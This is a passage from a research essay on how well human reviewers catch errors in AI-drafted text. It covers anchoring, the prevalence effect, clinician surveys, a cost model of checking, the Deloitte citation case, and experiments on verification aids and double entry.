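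Fluent AI prose could make errors harder to find even if reviewers don't trust it more. In a colleague's draft, a muddled sentence may be a sign that the writer did not understand the figures, so a reviewer knows where to look first. Bing's summary of Gap's results had no such sign. If AI prose is equally smooth everywhere, reviewers lose that clue and would catch fewer errors when they choose by feel which values to check, but not when they check every value.

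People can miss errors even when the AI's output isn't fluent prose. Participants in the emissions experiment read one plain sentence per figure and still accepted about a third of the wrong figures. The Greek teachers were swayed by just a mark, and Dratsch's radiologists by just a category.

Ordinary anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, whoever supplied it, explains much of this. The harsh mark of 5 was three points too low, and teachers who thought a colleague had given it left an average error of 1.4 points. The AI label added 0.2 to 0.3 points. Some of the 1.4 may not be due to anchoring, because some teachers may have disagreed that the work deserved an 8, and no group marked it without seeing the 5. Even so, the label's effect looks small by comparison.

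These figures can't be converted into detection rates. A teacher choosing between a 5 and an 8 can compromise on 6.5, but a reviewer who sees 5.9% in the draft and 3.9% in the source has no reason to settle on 4.9%. An average error of 1.5 points could mean that every teacher corrected the mark halfway, or that half corrected it fully and the other half left it unchanged, as a reviewer does when they miss an error.

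People rely on other people's work as well as on machines. The newer nurses in the 2026 hospital trial caught fewer errors as first checkers in a pair than alone, with no computer involved. Skitka compared students who had an automated aid with students who had no help, so a human helper who was right equally often might have made them just as inattentive.

An experiment could answer much of this question by giving reviewers the same report, with planted errors, and its source documents. Half would be told that a colleague wrote the report and half that an AI did. A third group would fill in the same values from the sources without seeing the report. The difference in accuracy between the first two groups would measure the effect of being told that an AI wrote the report, and the difference between those groups and the third would measure the effect of having a draft. If the researchers also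 recorded which sources each reviewer opened, they could distinguish reviewers who missed an error because they didn't check the source from those who checked it and still accepted the draft's value.

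## Does checking decline as AI drafts improve?

Reviewers can reasonably check less as drafts improve, because ten minutes of checking catches fewer errors on average when one draft in a hundred contains an error than when one in ten does. But they may cut back more than the improvement justifies. No study seems to have followed the same reviewers as their AI improved, so most of the evidence is indirect.

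### How much do professionals check?

In early 2026, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues surveyed 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania (*Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, 2026). Fifty-six of them used AI, mainly ChatGPT, for clinical documents at least once a week. They said they checked an average of 70% of the AI's outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Almost two thirds had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care.

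Users who trusted AI's accuracy more tended to check fewer outputs (rank correlation −0.31). Those who had come across a clinically relevant error said they checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for the others. Perhaps finding an error makes people more careful, but people who check more will also find more errors.

The 70% is self-reported, and more than half of the invited staff did not reply. The other 30% did not necessarily go into the record unread. A doctor with limited time might reasonably read every discharge summary word by word but only skim a leaflet for patients. Stoiacovici and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't distinguish such selective checking from complacency.

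*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British general practitioners, 141 of whom used an AI scribe. Among these users, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes. The share of notes they corrected varied widely, with 41% saying they corrected nearly all and 16% no more than a tenth. Doctors who correct nearly every note are probably rewording it as well as fixing errors. Those who correct few may be inattentive, or the scribe may handle their consultations well. Users reported more errors when several people were in the room or the patient had a complex history.

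Editing records are more objective than surveys. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a 2024 pilot in which 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, created 7,545 notes with an AI scribe. The vendor could supply editing data for 960 of them. In the median note, physicians changed 9% of the words, but the average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 143 of the 960 notes (15%) unedited.

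Physicians may leave a note unedited because they read it carefully and found nothing to fix. The physicians in the pilot also assessed 356 notes for errors. They had no concerns about 68% of them, and 94.7% were free of errors that they thought could cause serious harm. If the 960 notes were of similar quality, physicians edited most of the error-free ones too, presumably for style or emphasis. A physician can also correct a misspelt name at the top of a note and sign the rest unread, so an edit doesn't prove careful reading.

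The pilot's researchers suggest tracking the share of unedited notes to spot changes in vigilance. But if that share rose from 15% to 40% after a software upgrade, the physicians might be reading less carefully, or the scribe might be producing better notes. A hospital could find out which by checking a sample of unedited notes and a sample of all the scribe's raw drafts against the recordings, then comparing the error rates. If physicians read their notes and fix the errors, the unedited notes should contain far fewer errors than the drafts. If the two rates are about the same, physicians are not reading the unedited notes carefully.

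### When errors become rare

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, cutting the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the effect with baggage X-rays, mammograms and driving hazards.

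People can miss fewer targets in total even when their miss rate is higher. At Wolfe's rates, people searching 1,000 images would miss 35 targets if there were 500, but only 3 if there were 10. A better AI would leave more errors in the finished text only if the miss rate rose by a larger factor than the number of errors fell.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people set a much stricter threshold for reporting a target when targets were rare, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. According to a leading theory, people also stop searching sooner. Stopping early is probably the bigger danger with AI drafts, because changing the threshold doesn't help with values the reviewer never looks up.

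Professionals such as radiologists were about as susceptible as novices. The shift was larger when participants learned after every search whether they had been right, and most reviewers at work get no such feedback. But a reviewer who looks values up gets some feedback, because every match with the source confirms that errors are rare. The true effect may also be smaller than the combined estimate, since small studies reported the largest shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias.

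None of those experiments used prose, and the closest tests on text involve email. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) gave participants 300 email interactions, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, but at that rate each participant faced only about three. The paper describes a "prevalence paradox", in which software that blocks more attacks makes people more likely to fall for those that remain. *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (Wei, 2023), a master's thesis, tried to replicate the result with real emails and found no significant difference in misses, threshold or sensitivity.

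So it is unclear whether the prevalence effect applies to text, and neither experiment asked people to compare a statement with its source.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) nevertheless uses the effect to argue that very accurate AI output can cost more to verify. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. Better AI may also give reviewers more to check. If AI triples the number of applications to a regulator and better screening halves the regulator's error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by 50%.

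### How much checking is worthwhile?

In *Counting the Bandages*, the independent researcher Lijo (2026) calculates how much a perfectly rational reviewer would check. Lijo collected no data on people, so the result is a standard to compare reviewers with, not a finding about how they behave.

In the model, a share q of drafts contain an error, and no draft contains more than one. If a draft has an error, a reviewer who checks for V minutes finds it with probability

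1 − exp(−V/κ),

where κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error. The formula comes from search theory, which the US Navy used in the 1940s, and it describes someone who keeps looking without any clue to where the target is. If κ is 5 minutes, the reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the error within 5 minutes, 86% within 10 and 95% within 15. Each extra minute adds less than the one before.

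Repairing an error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes. An escaped error costs c minutes later, often of somebody else's time. The reviewer wants to minimise the total, so she should continue as long as another minute of checking saves more than a minute on average. That saving is the chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered error, q × exp(−V/κ), times the chance of finding it in the next minute, roughly 1/κ, times the c − R minutes that finding it saves. Setting the product equal to one minute gives the best checking time:

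V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R).

If fewer than q† of the drafts contain an error, even the first minute isn't worth spending and the best checking time is zero.

Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, all in minutes, so a missed error takes up ten hours. Then q† is 5/590, or 0.85%.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors caught | Errors escaping per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
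| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reviewer saves eight minutes per draft, but just as many errors remain after her review. She always stops checking when the chance of a remaining error falls to 0.85%, so a better draft only lets her stop sooner. Fewer errors remain only once the AI's error rate falls below q†, where she no longer checks at all.

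A falling detection rate is therefore weak evidence of complacency. A manager who tested this reviewer with planted errors would see her detection rate fall from 92% to 58% as the drafts improved, and might conclude that she had lost interest, even though she had adjusted her checking optimally. To reduce escaped errors, the organisation could make checking quicker, for example by showing the evidence beside each claim. Halving κ in the example would halve the number of escaped errors at either of the two higher error rates.

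### Where the model fails

The number of escaped errors stays constant only if the reviewer's search is never quite complete. In a short table, however, she can check every value. Suppose she must choose between a complete check and none. If a complete check takes 27 minutes and an escaped error wastes 600 minutes, checking is worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. At an error rate of 5%, she checks every draft and, if she makes no mistakes, no errors escape. At 4%, she checks none and 40 errors escape per 1,000 drafts. The AI with the lower error rate saves time overall but leaves more errors in the finished work.

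The model also assumes that errors remain equally easy to find as the AI improves, but the obvious ones may disappear first. If the remaining errors took twice as long to find, so that κ rose to 10 minutes, q† would double to 1.7%. A reviewer of drafts with a 2% error rate would then check each draft for less than two minutes, and about 17 errors would escape per 1,000 drafts, twice as many as when the error rate was 10%.

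Another assumption is that the reviewer decides in advance how long to check. If she instead stops as soon as she finds an error, she misses slightly more errors as the AI improves. Lijo calculates that she misses errors in 0.60% of drafts when the AI's error rate is 30%, 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%. The simple formula for checking time does not hold with other detection curves.

The model also leaves out false alarms and assumes that repaired drafts are correct. Its limit of one error per draft suits a short clinical note better than a long report. It doesn't allow for a reviewer who finds one wrong figure in a report and so has reason to look harder at the rest.

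### Believing the AI is better than it is

Lijo also assumes the reviewer knows the AI's true error rate, but real reviewers rarely do. If she believes it is 1% when it is really 10%, she checks for less than a minute instead of 12, and 85 errors escape per 1,000 drafts instead of 8.5. This underestimate wastes 33.5 minutes per draft, counting the harm from those errors as lost time. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only 7 minutes per draft.

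Lijo tested this part of the model with AI reviewers. Each draft was a brief that gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, or nine figures. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as swapped digits or a figure from the wrong period. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. In the prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours, so a complete check is again worthwhile when the chance that a draft contains an error is above 4.5%.

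When the prompt gave the true error rate, the model checked more figures at higher rates, but the increase was abrupt, whereas the formula predicts a gradual one. In 96% of reviews, it looked up either none or all of the nine figures. It usually checked none at an error rate of 2% and always checked all nine at 10% or above.

In the main test, 12 of the 40 drafts (30%) contained an error. When the prompt gave this error rate, no errors remained after review. When the prompt gave a rate of 3% instead, the model looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews and missed nine of the 12 errors, leaving a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs. It corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so the nine remained because it hadn't looked up the relevant lines.

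Adding a warning hardly helped. Lijo repeated the 3% test with an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified, and the model still missed errors in 17.5% of briefs. In 26 of the 40 reviews, it called the 3% figure unverified but then checked nothing.

Given what its prompt said, the model had good reason to skip the complete check, since 3% is below the 4.5% at which a complete check is worthwhile, so this was not complacency in the usual sense. The experiment shows how badly a wrong error rate can mislead a reviewer who calculates whether to check, but not whether boredom or habit would lead a person to skip checks too. It also tested only one reviewing model, with the costs stated in its prompt. Something similar could still happen if managers told reviewers that the AI was 97% accurate based on a test on easier documents.

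An organisation also cannot quickly establish that an AI is good enough to leave unchecked. Lijo calculates that someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%. In the same experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 briefs with no natural errors. That is enough to justify skipping review when the threshold is 4.5%, but not when it is 0.85%.

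### Sensible economy or complacency?

Reviewers are complacent when they check less than they would if they knew the real error rate and how much harm a missed error does. Checking times and detection rates also fall when reviewers have good reason to check less, so a drop in either may not indicate complacency.

Reviewers may also skip checks to save their own time, even when this loses the organisation more time overall. Suppose an escaped error takes up ten hours of other people's time but only one hour of the reviewer's. If she counts only her own time, q† is 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. She would not check drafts from an AI that made errors in 10% of them, so 100 errors would escape per 1,000 drafts. Making her deal with the errors she misses might help, but training her to pay attention would not help much.

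Research on visual search suggests that calculation is only part of the explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present either 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute misses of the rarer targets mainly to mind wandering, which isn't a deliberate way to save time. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewarding people more for rare targets helped them find those targets, but when reward and prevalence conflicted, prevalence had the stronger effect. So people do respond to stakes, though perhaps less than they should.

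Lijo suggests that experimenters could separate the two explanations by varying the stakes or telling participants the error rate. For AI drafts, researchers could give each participant a long series of drafts with their sources. Some participants would get errors in 10% of the drafts and others in 2%. The researchers would tell half of each group the true rate, vary the penalty for missing an error, and record which sources each person opened.

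A reviewer who sensibly limits her checking to save effort should check more as soon as the penalty for missed errors rises. If she already knows that the error rate is constant, she should not check less after twenty clean drafts, whereas a complacent reviewer would gradually check less despite knowing the rate. If reviewers who know the rate check much more than those who have to guess it, the problem is mistaken trust, and publishing accurate error rates would help.

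Recording which sources reviewers open matters because errors are scarce. Estimating a detection rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 errors, or 5,000 drafts if 2% contain an error. Records of opened sources show whether the reviewer looked at them for every draft, including those without errors.

### The Deloitte report

In July 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department about the system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. In August, a journalist passed on an academic's concerns about the references. Letters later released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) list two works by Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, which the report cited on six pages, and an article by Carolyn Adams that nobody could find. The report also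 gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. Paoli (2025) reported that it also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

Deloitte had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case. It confirmed that this had probably contributed to the errors. It issued a corrected version in September and refunded more than A$97,000, but stood by the report's findings and recommendations.

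Neither Deloitte nor the department caught the errors before the department published the report. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", so the case doesn't show that reviewers looked for errors and missed them.

Perhaps they thought that little could go wrong with formatting citations. If so, they were wrong to save time there. Searching for a book's title takes a minute or two, while the refund alone would pay for 325 hours of work at A$300 an hour. If finding a false reference takes two minutes on average and missing one loses the equivalent of 325 hours, checking is worthwhile under Lijo's formula unless fewer than about one report in 10,000 contains a false reference. Most false references never lead to a refund, so the threshold is higher, but even if only one in a hundred did, it would be about 1%.

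## Which aids help a reviewer check a claim against its source?

To check a claim, a reviewer has to find the passage in the source record that confirms or contradicts it. Software can shorten the search by showing the relevant passage, linking to it, explaining why an answer is right, or marking the words most likely to be wrong. In Lijo's model, halving the time it takes to find an error can halve the number of errors that go undetected. But a link or a confident explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, because the reviewer may feel that somebody has already checked it.

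In experiments so far, people have checked claims better with the original text than with an AI's explanation of it. Most of these experiments used short answers or single facts, so they are better evidence about checking one value than about checking a long report.

### The source text or an explanation of it

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, had 162 members of the public check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each participant judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% were plausible errors that the researchers had instructed a language model to write, such as "Alberta, Canada" for a study in Scotland.

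One group could open the whole article. A second group saw three paragraphs that a search program chose because they shared words with the answer. The third group saw only an AI's explanation of the answer.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
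| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Detection rate (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| False-alarm rate (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Irons and colleagues show the detection rates only in a chart, but the other figures allow an estimate. Errors that participants catch count towards accuracy, and errors they miss count towards acceptance. With 30% of the answers wrong,

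detection rate = ½ + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6.

Participants who saw the explanation accepted about 59% of the wrong answers, compared with 26% for those who had the whole article and 19% for those who had the paragraphs. Their overall accuracy was only slightly lower because most answers were correct and they rejected very few of those, and the difference could be due to chance. They were as confident as the other groups, so they evidently did not realise how many errors they were missing.

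The group with the paragraphs caught the most errors but also rejected the most correct answers. The three groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an estimated d′ of about 2.0 with the whole article, 1.9 with the paragraphs and 1.8 with the explanation. They differed mainly in their readiness to reject any answer, which the paragraphs increased and the explanation reduced.

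The paragraphs did save time. At the rates in the table, a reviewer checking the draft from the first section (1,000 values, 20 errors) against the whole source would need about 13 hours and catch 15 errors. With the paragraphs, she would need 9 hours and catch 16, but she would flag about 155 correct values instead of 90. Looking up all her flags in the full source would bring the total to about 11 hours, still a small saving. With the explanations, she would finish in 7 hours but catch only 8 errors.

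For short answers such as a location, the kind of evidence made no detectable difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, such as the main threats to an animal, the evidence may be spread across the article. Participants with the whole article judged these more accurately than those with the explanation, and perhaps also than those with the paragraphs. A reviewer can't confirm a summary from three paragraphs that omit some of its evidence, and Irons and colleagues suggest that participants in this position tended to reject the answer.

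The result for explanations comes with a large qualification, because the researchers misled participants about what the explanations were. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes generated objections anyway. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people mistake a one-sided argument for an independent check. An explanation that gave the case for and against an answer might do less harm.

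The way the program chose the paragraphs could also make misattributed numbers harder to catch. A program that searches for words from the draft's answer may find the passage the number came from. For Bing's 37.4%, it would probably find the line about Gap's unadjusted gross margin, which makes the error look right. Searching for "third-quarter adjusted gross margin" without the number would avoid this. The wrong answers that Irons and colleagues give as examples are invented, not misattributed, so their experiment provides little evidence about this problem.

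An earlier experiment also found source passages more helpful than explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), participants judged whether claims were true. On the claims that ChatGPT explained wrongly, they were right 35% of the time with its explanation, 49% with no help and 54% with retrieved passages.

### Links that most people don't open

AI products often give links instead of passages, so the reviewer has to open the page and find the evidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictitious AI. Half the responses were wrong. Each response came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

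| Shown with the AI's answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Links | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and links | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Participants given only links rejected more wrong answers and fewer correct ones, so they were not simply more suspicious. Explanations made participants accept more answers, both correct and wrong, and adding an explanation to the links removed most of the links' gain in detecting wrong answers.

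All the detection rates are low because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly. For example, one question asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Many participants presumably found the wrong answer more plausible from the start, which would also explain why those with no help rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones.

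Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When participants opened a link, they rejected 37% of the wrong answers, compared with 24% when they didn't, and they took about twice as long. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may come from the kind of person who clicks. Even when they opened a link, they accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were real and mostly accurate.

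Links can also make people more confident in wrong answers. When the AI gave a wrong answer and no explanation, participants' confidence in their own final answer averaged 4.9 out of 7 without links and 5.4 with them. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

A few of the explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the answer "yes", then listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which would put about half of the continent's people in Brazil. Participants rejected only 30% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 17% of those with consistent ones. Contradictory explanations appeared in three questions, so the difference may be due to those questions being easier.

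### Warnings and search results

Two experiments by largely the same research group allow a rough comparison between warning people about errors and giving them evidence. The first, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), had 419 people rate AI answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Some answers were genuine, some contained a minor fabrication and some a major one. For a question about the sun's colour when seen from space, the genuine answer was white, the minor fabrication was pale violet, and the major one was neon green, which space agencies were supposedly keeping secret. Half the participants saw a general warning that the answers might contain inaccurate information.

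In the second experiment, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025, *Catch Me if You Search*) replaced the warning with search results and analysed the ratings of 560 people. One group saw the top three Google results for each question next to the AI's answer. Another had to run a search and upload a screenshot of the results, so they could not ignore the search the way most of Kim's participants ignored the links. In both groups, about 91% of the results contained a correct answer.

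| Average accuracy rating | Genuine answer | Minor fabrication | Major fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: no warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| 2024: warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| 2025: no search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| 2025: search results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| 2025: participant ran the search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results helped people tell fabrications from genuine answers, lowering the ratings of both kinds of fabrication but not those of genuine answers. They didn't help enough to expose most minor fabrications, which still averaged about 3.4, on the accurate side of the scale. Supplying the results lowered the ratings of fabrications about as much as making participants search did. Only participants who searched for themselves rated genuine answers higher, perhaps because people are wary of evidence that an AI offers in its own support. As with the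 Greek teachers' marks, these averages can't be turned into detection rates.

The warning had a smaller effect, but it also left the ratings of genuine answers unchanged. This is a little surprising, since a general warning does not indicate which answers are wrong. Perhaps it prompted people to compare each answer with what they already knew. That can help with a violet sun, but a reviewer who knew nothing about Gap's results would have had no reason to doubt the 5.9% margin.

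Participants who saw search results rated the AI lower overall than participants who did not, about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55, presumably because they noticed more of its mistakes. A company that sells an AI product may therefore have little incentive to make the product's errors easy to find.

A later test of warnings gave mixed results. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested 400 people on logic questions from a law school entrance test and on estimating quantities. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o, half of which was bad by design, and could change their answer. A reminder to verify the information helped participants choose between good and bad advice on the logic questions, but not on the estimates. It did not significantly improve their final answers on either task.

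Participants in that test had no source to check against, so the test measured their judgement rather than how well they checked claims. They also saw the reminder only a few times. The researchers expect people to start ignoring a fixed warning if they see it often, and an office reviewer might see the same warning hundreds of times a month.

### Showing where a number came from

To catch a misattributed number, a reviewer has to know how the AI obtained it. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that shows how it obtained statistics about visits to a shopping website.

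In one example, a chatbot writes that 31.3% of users drop out between the cart and the checkout. Pointing at the number opens a panel that shows how it was calculated. The software selected mobile visitors from South Africa, found that 67.3% of them put something in the cart and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first. The 31.3% is therefore a share of all these visitors. Of those who put something in the cart, about 47% dropped out. A reviewer who searched the results for 31.3 would not learn which group the percentage refers to.

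Law and colleagues tested the panel in two experiments with 90 people each. One group saw the panel, another saw the computer code for the analysis, and a third saw only the statements. All three groups rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

In the first experiment, all ten statements were correct. The average rating was 0.93 with no evidence, 2.44 with the code and 2.55 with the panel. An impressive-looking panel with meaningless content might also have raised the ratings, so this result alone does not show that people checked better. In the second experiment, four of the ten statements were wrong.

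| Shown with the statement | Rating of correct statements | Rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Panel | 2.79 | −2.17 |

People with the panel separated correct from wrong statements almost perfectly, but the software had marked all four errors in red, both in the statement and in the panel. Participants therefore mostly had to trust the marks rather than find errors themselves. No group saw the panel without the red marks, so the experiment can't show how much the steps themselves helped.

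The code result is better evidence that showing the analysis helps, because the code had no red marks. Seeing the code raised the ratings of correct statements and lowered those of wrong ones, although about half the people in that group were beginners at programming or had never programmed.

The panel has not yet been tested on the hardest case, an error that the software misses. One of the wrong statements was that email brought in 45% of the traffic from people aged 45 to 70, when 45% was the figure for all ages. Without the red mark, a reader would have had to notice that the panel had no step selecting visitors by age. The fact-checking version of the chatbot shows statements that pass the check in blue, so an error that the software missed would look approved.

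An aid that links a claim to its basis without judging it can speed up review but lead reviewers to miss more errors. *HoT* (2025) tested such an aid with 63 students, who decided whether AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Some saw coloured highlights connecting facts in the answer to facts in the question, and the others saw the same answers without highlights. With the highlights, the average time fell from 62 to 47 seconds. Students accepted more of the correct answers (84% instead of 79%) but caught fewer of the wrong ones (55% instead of 72%).

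The AI that wrote each answer had chosen the highlights, so even a wrong answer appeared to have support in the question. The researchers argue that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because AI answers are usually right. By their figures, this holds as long as fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. But highlights would be a poor choice for an error review, because they would reduce false alarms while letting more errors through.

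### What happens to the errors an aid doesn't mark?

Other aids mark the parts of a draft that seem most doubtful. A language model assigns a probability to each small piece of text it generates, and the simplest method is to highlight the pieces with low probabilities. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested this method with 30 programmers at a large technology company, who corrected three short AI-written programs: one with these highlights, one with none, and one with highlights on the pieces that most programmers in an earlier group had changed.

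The low-probability highlights did not help. They often fell on correct code, such as the start of a new section, because a model can be unsure how to phrase something without being wrong about it. Highlights based on earlier programmers' changes were more useful. With them, programmers finished in 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 9.6 with the low-probability highlights and 9.3 with none. They also passed 50% of the tests, compared with 30% and 38%, but these differences could be due to chance. Highlights this good are hard to get for a new draft, because here six people had already corrected each program.

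The programmers left 87% of the unmarked pieces alone when the marks came from earlier changes, compared with 79% of all pieces when there were no marks. These figures would differ even if the marks had no influence, because the 79% includes the pieces that most needed changing, so the gap may not mean that the programmers neglected unmarked code. One program offers a more direct test, because correcting only the marked error left a rarer fault in place. Three of nine programmers with the marks left that fault in, as did two of eleven without marks, but these groups are too small to show whether the marks led programmers to neglect unmarked code.

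*To Rely or Not to Rely?* also tested highlighting low-probability text. On the logic questions, the highlights made people more likely to reject bad advice, but people also seemed to follow less of the good advice. On the estimates, people became less willing to adopt good advice in full. The highlights seem to have made people more suspicious of advice in general rather than better at spotting bad advice.

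A more elaborate aid points reviewers to particular claims and suggests how each might be wrong. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this aid with 18 people, who could make only five checks on each long AI answer. When every sentence had a label showing how well supported it seemed, participants wasted an average of 1.75 of their five checks on text that contained no error. With the new aid they wasted 0.13, and they finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their verdicts on what they checked were right 72.5% of the time instead of 62.5%, but with so few people this difference could be due to chance.

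The aid clearly helped people choose what to check. Thirteen participants said it drew their attention to details they would otherwise have assumed were correct, such as a birthplace. But one said there was "no way" they would verify an unmarked sentence, and another admitted not reading the unmarked text very carefully. Because everyone had only five checks, the experiment does not show what share of all the errors they would have found in a full review.

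Some programs ask a model the same question several times and mark the claims that vary. As *SpanUQ* (2026) points out, these programs assign their lowest uncertainty to errors that the model repeats every time, so these errors may go unmarked, and readers may assume that somebody has checked the unmarked text.

Whether marks help overall depends on how many errors they cover and how much they distract the reviewer from the rest. In the breast-screening study, readers caught 71% of certain cancers without AI prompts but only 39% when the prompts failed to mark them. Suppose a reviewer of AI drafts has the same two rates and catches 95% of the errors an aid marks. She will catch more errors with the aid than without it only if it marks more than 57% of them. If it marks only 40%, her detection rate falls from 71% to 61%.

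Some automatic detectors may work well enough to help reviewers. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), one detector's marks overlapped 75% of the passages that people had labelled as errors. An organisation cannot assume the same coverage for its own drafts, but it could estimate coverage by having someone check a random sample of unmarked values against the source.

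## Which ways of organising the review catch more errors?

The method with the best evidence is to have the reviewer record each value from the source before seeing the draft's value, then have a computer compare the two. This works well when values are simply copied from the source, but helps much less when someone has to interpret it.

### Reading the draft or filling in a blank

Typing data a second time catches more errors than comparing paper and screen by eye, but it takes longer. *Double Entry* (Maxim, Curtis and colleagues, 2015) examines how much longer. In the study, 101 students checked a spreadsheet containing planted errors against 20 data sheets of 26 items each, using one of four randomly assigned methods.

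| Method | Errors left, compared with double entry | Extra time that double entry took |
|---|---|---|
| Double entry | Same | None |
| Reading the paper aloud to oneself | 2 times as many | 34% |
| Comparing paper and screen by eye | 2.4 times as many | 45% |
| Listening while a partner reads the paper aloud | 4.7 times as many | 60% |

At that rate, checking a draft with 1,000 values would take about 19 hours instead of 13. Listening to a partner came last here, although it did well in an earlier experiment in which only seven students used it.

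Filling in every blank also takes the same effort whether the draft is right or wrong, which is an advantage over requiring a typed correction for each flagged value. Participants in the emissions experiment flagged fewer values because they had to type a correction for each one.

Double entry can still fail when the reviewer resolves mismatches. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, whenever participants who used double entry left an error, they had made the two entries match each other instead of the paper original, sometimes adding a new error. The researchers suggest giving the mismatches to a new person. A reviewer who had written 38.7% for Gap's adjusted gross margin and then saw Bing's 37.4% could make the same mistake, because she would find 37.4% in the announcement too and might decide that her own figure was wrong.

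Extracting a number from a research paper can take much more judgement than copying one from a form. *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019) describes an experiment in which 26 pairs of people extracted data from six papers each, using each of three methods on two papers. When one person extracted the data and the other checked them, 16% of the items were wrong or missing. When both people extracted the data independently and then settled their differences, 15% were wrong or missing. The third method added software to the first, linking each entry to its place in the paper, and 17% were wrong or missing. The links did not reduce errors, but they do record where each value came from.

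Independent extraction took about 66 minutes longer per paper than ordinary verification. An earlier report on the same trial by Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, gave a gap of 52 minutes and a median of 121 items per paper. One percentage point of 121 items is about one item, so independent extraction took roughly an extra hour for each error avoided.

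The older experiment by Buscemi and colleagues is weaker evidence for independent extraction than it first appears, because the 21.7% advantage it found is almost certainly a relative difference, not a gap of 21.7 percentage points. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* uses "risk difference" in its text but "relative difference" in the key to its tables. A gap of 21.7 points also doesn't fit the ranges in Gartlehner (2025), *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a presentation that draws on both experiments and gives error rates of 16% to 24% after verification and 14% to 16% after independent extraction. If verification left 18% wrong, a relative drop of 21.7% would be about 4 points.

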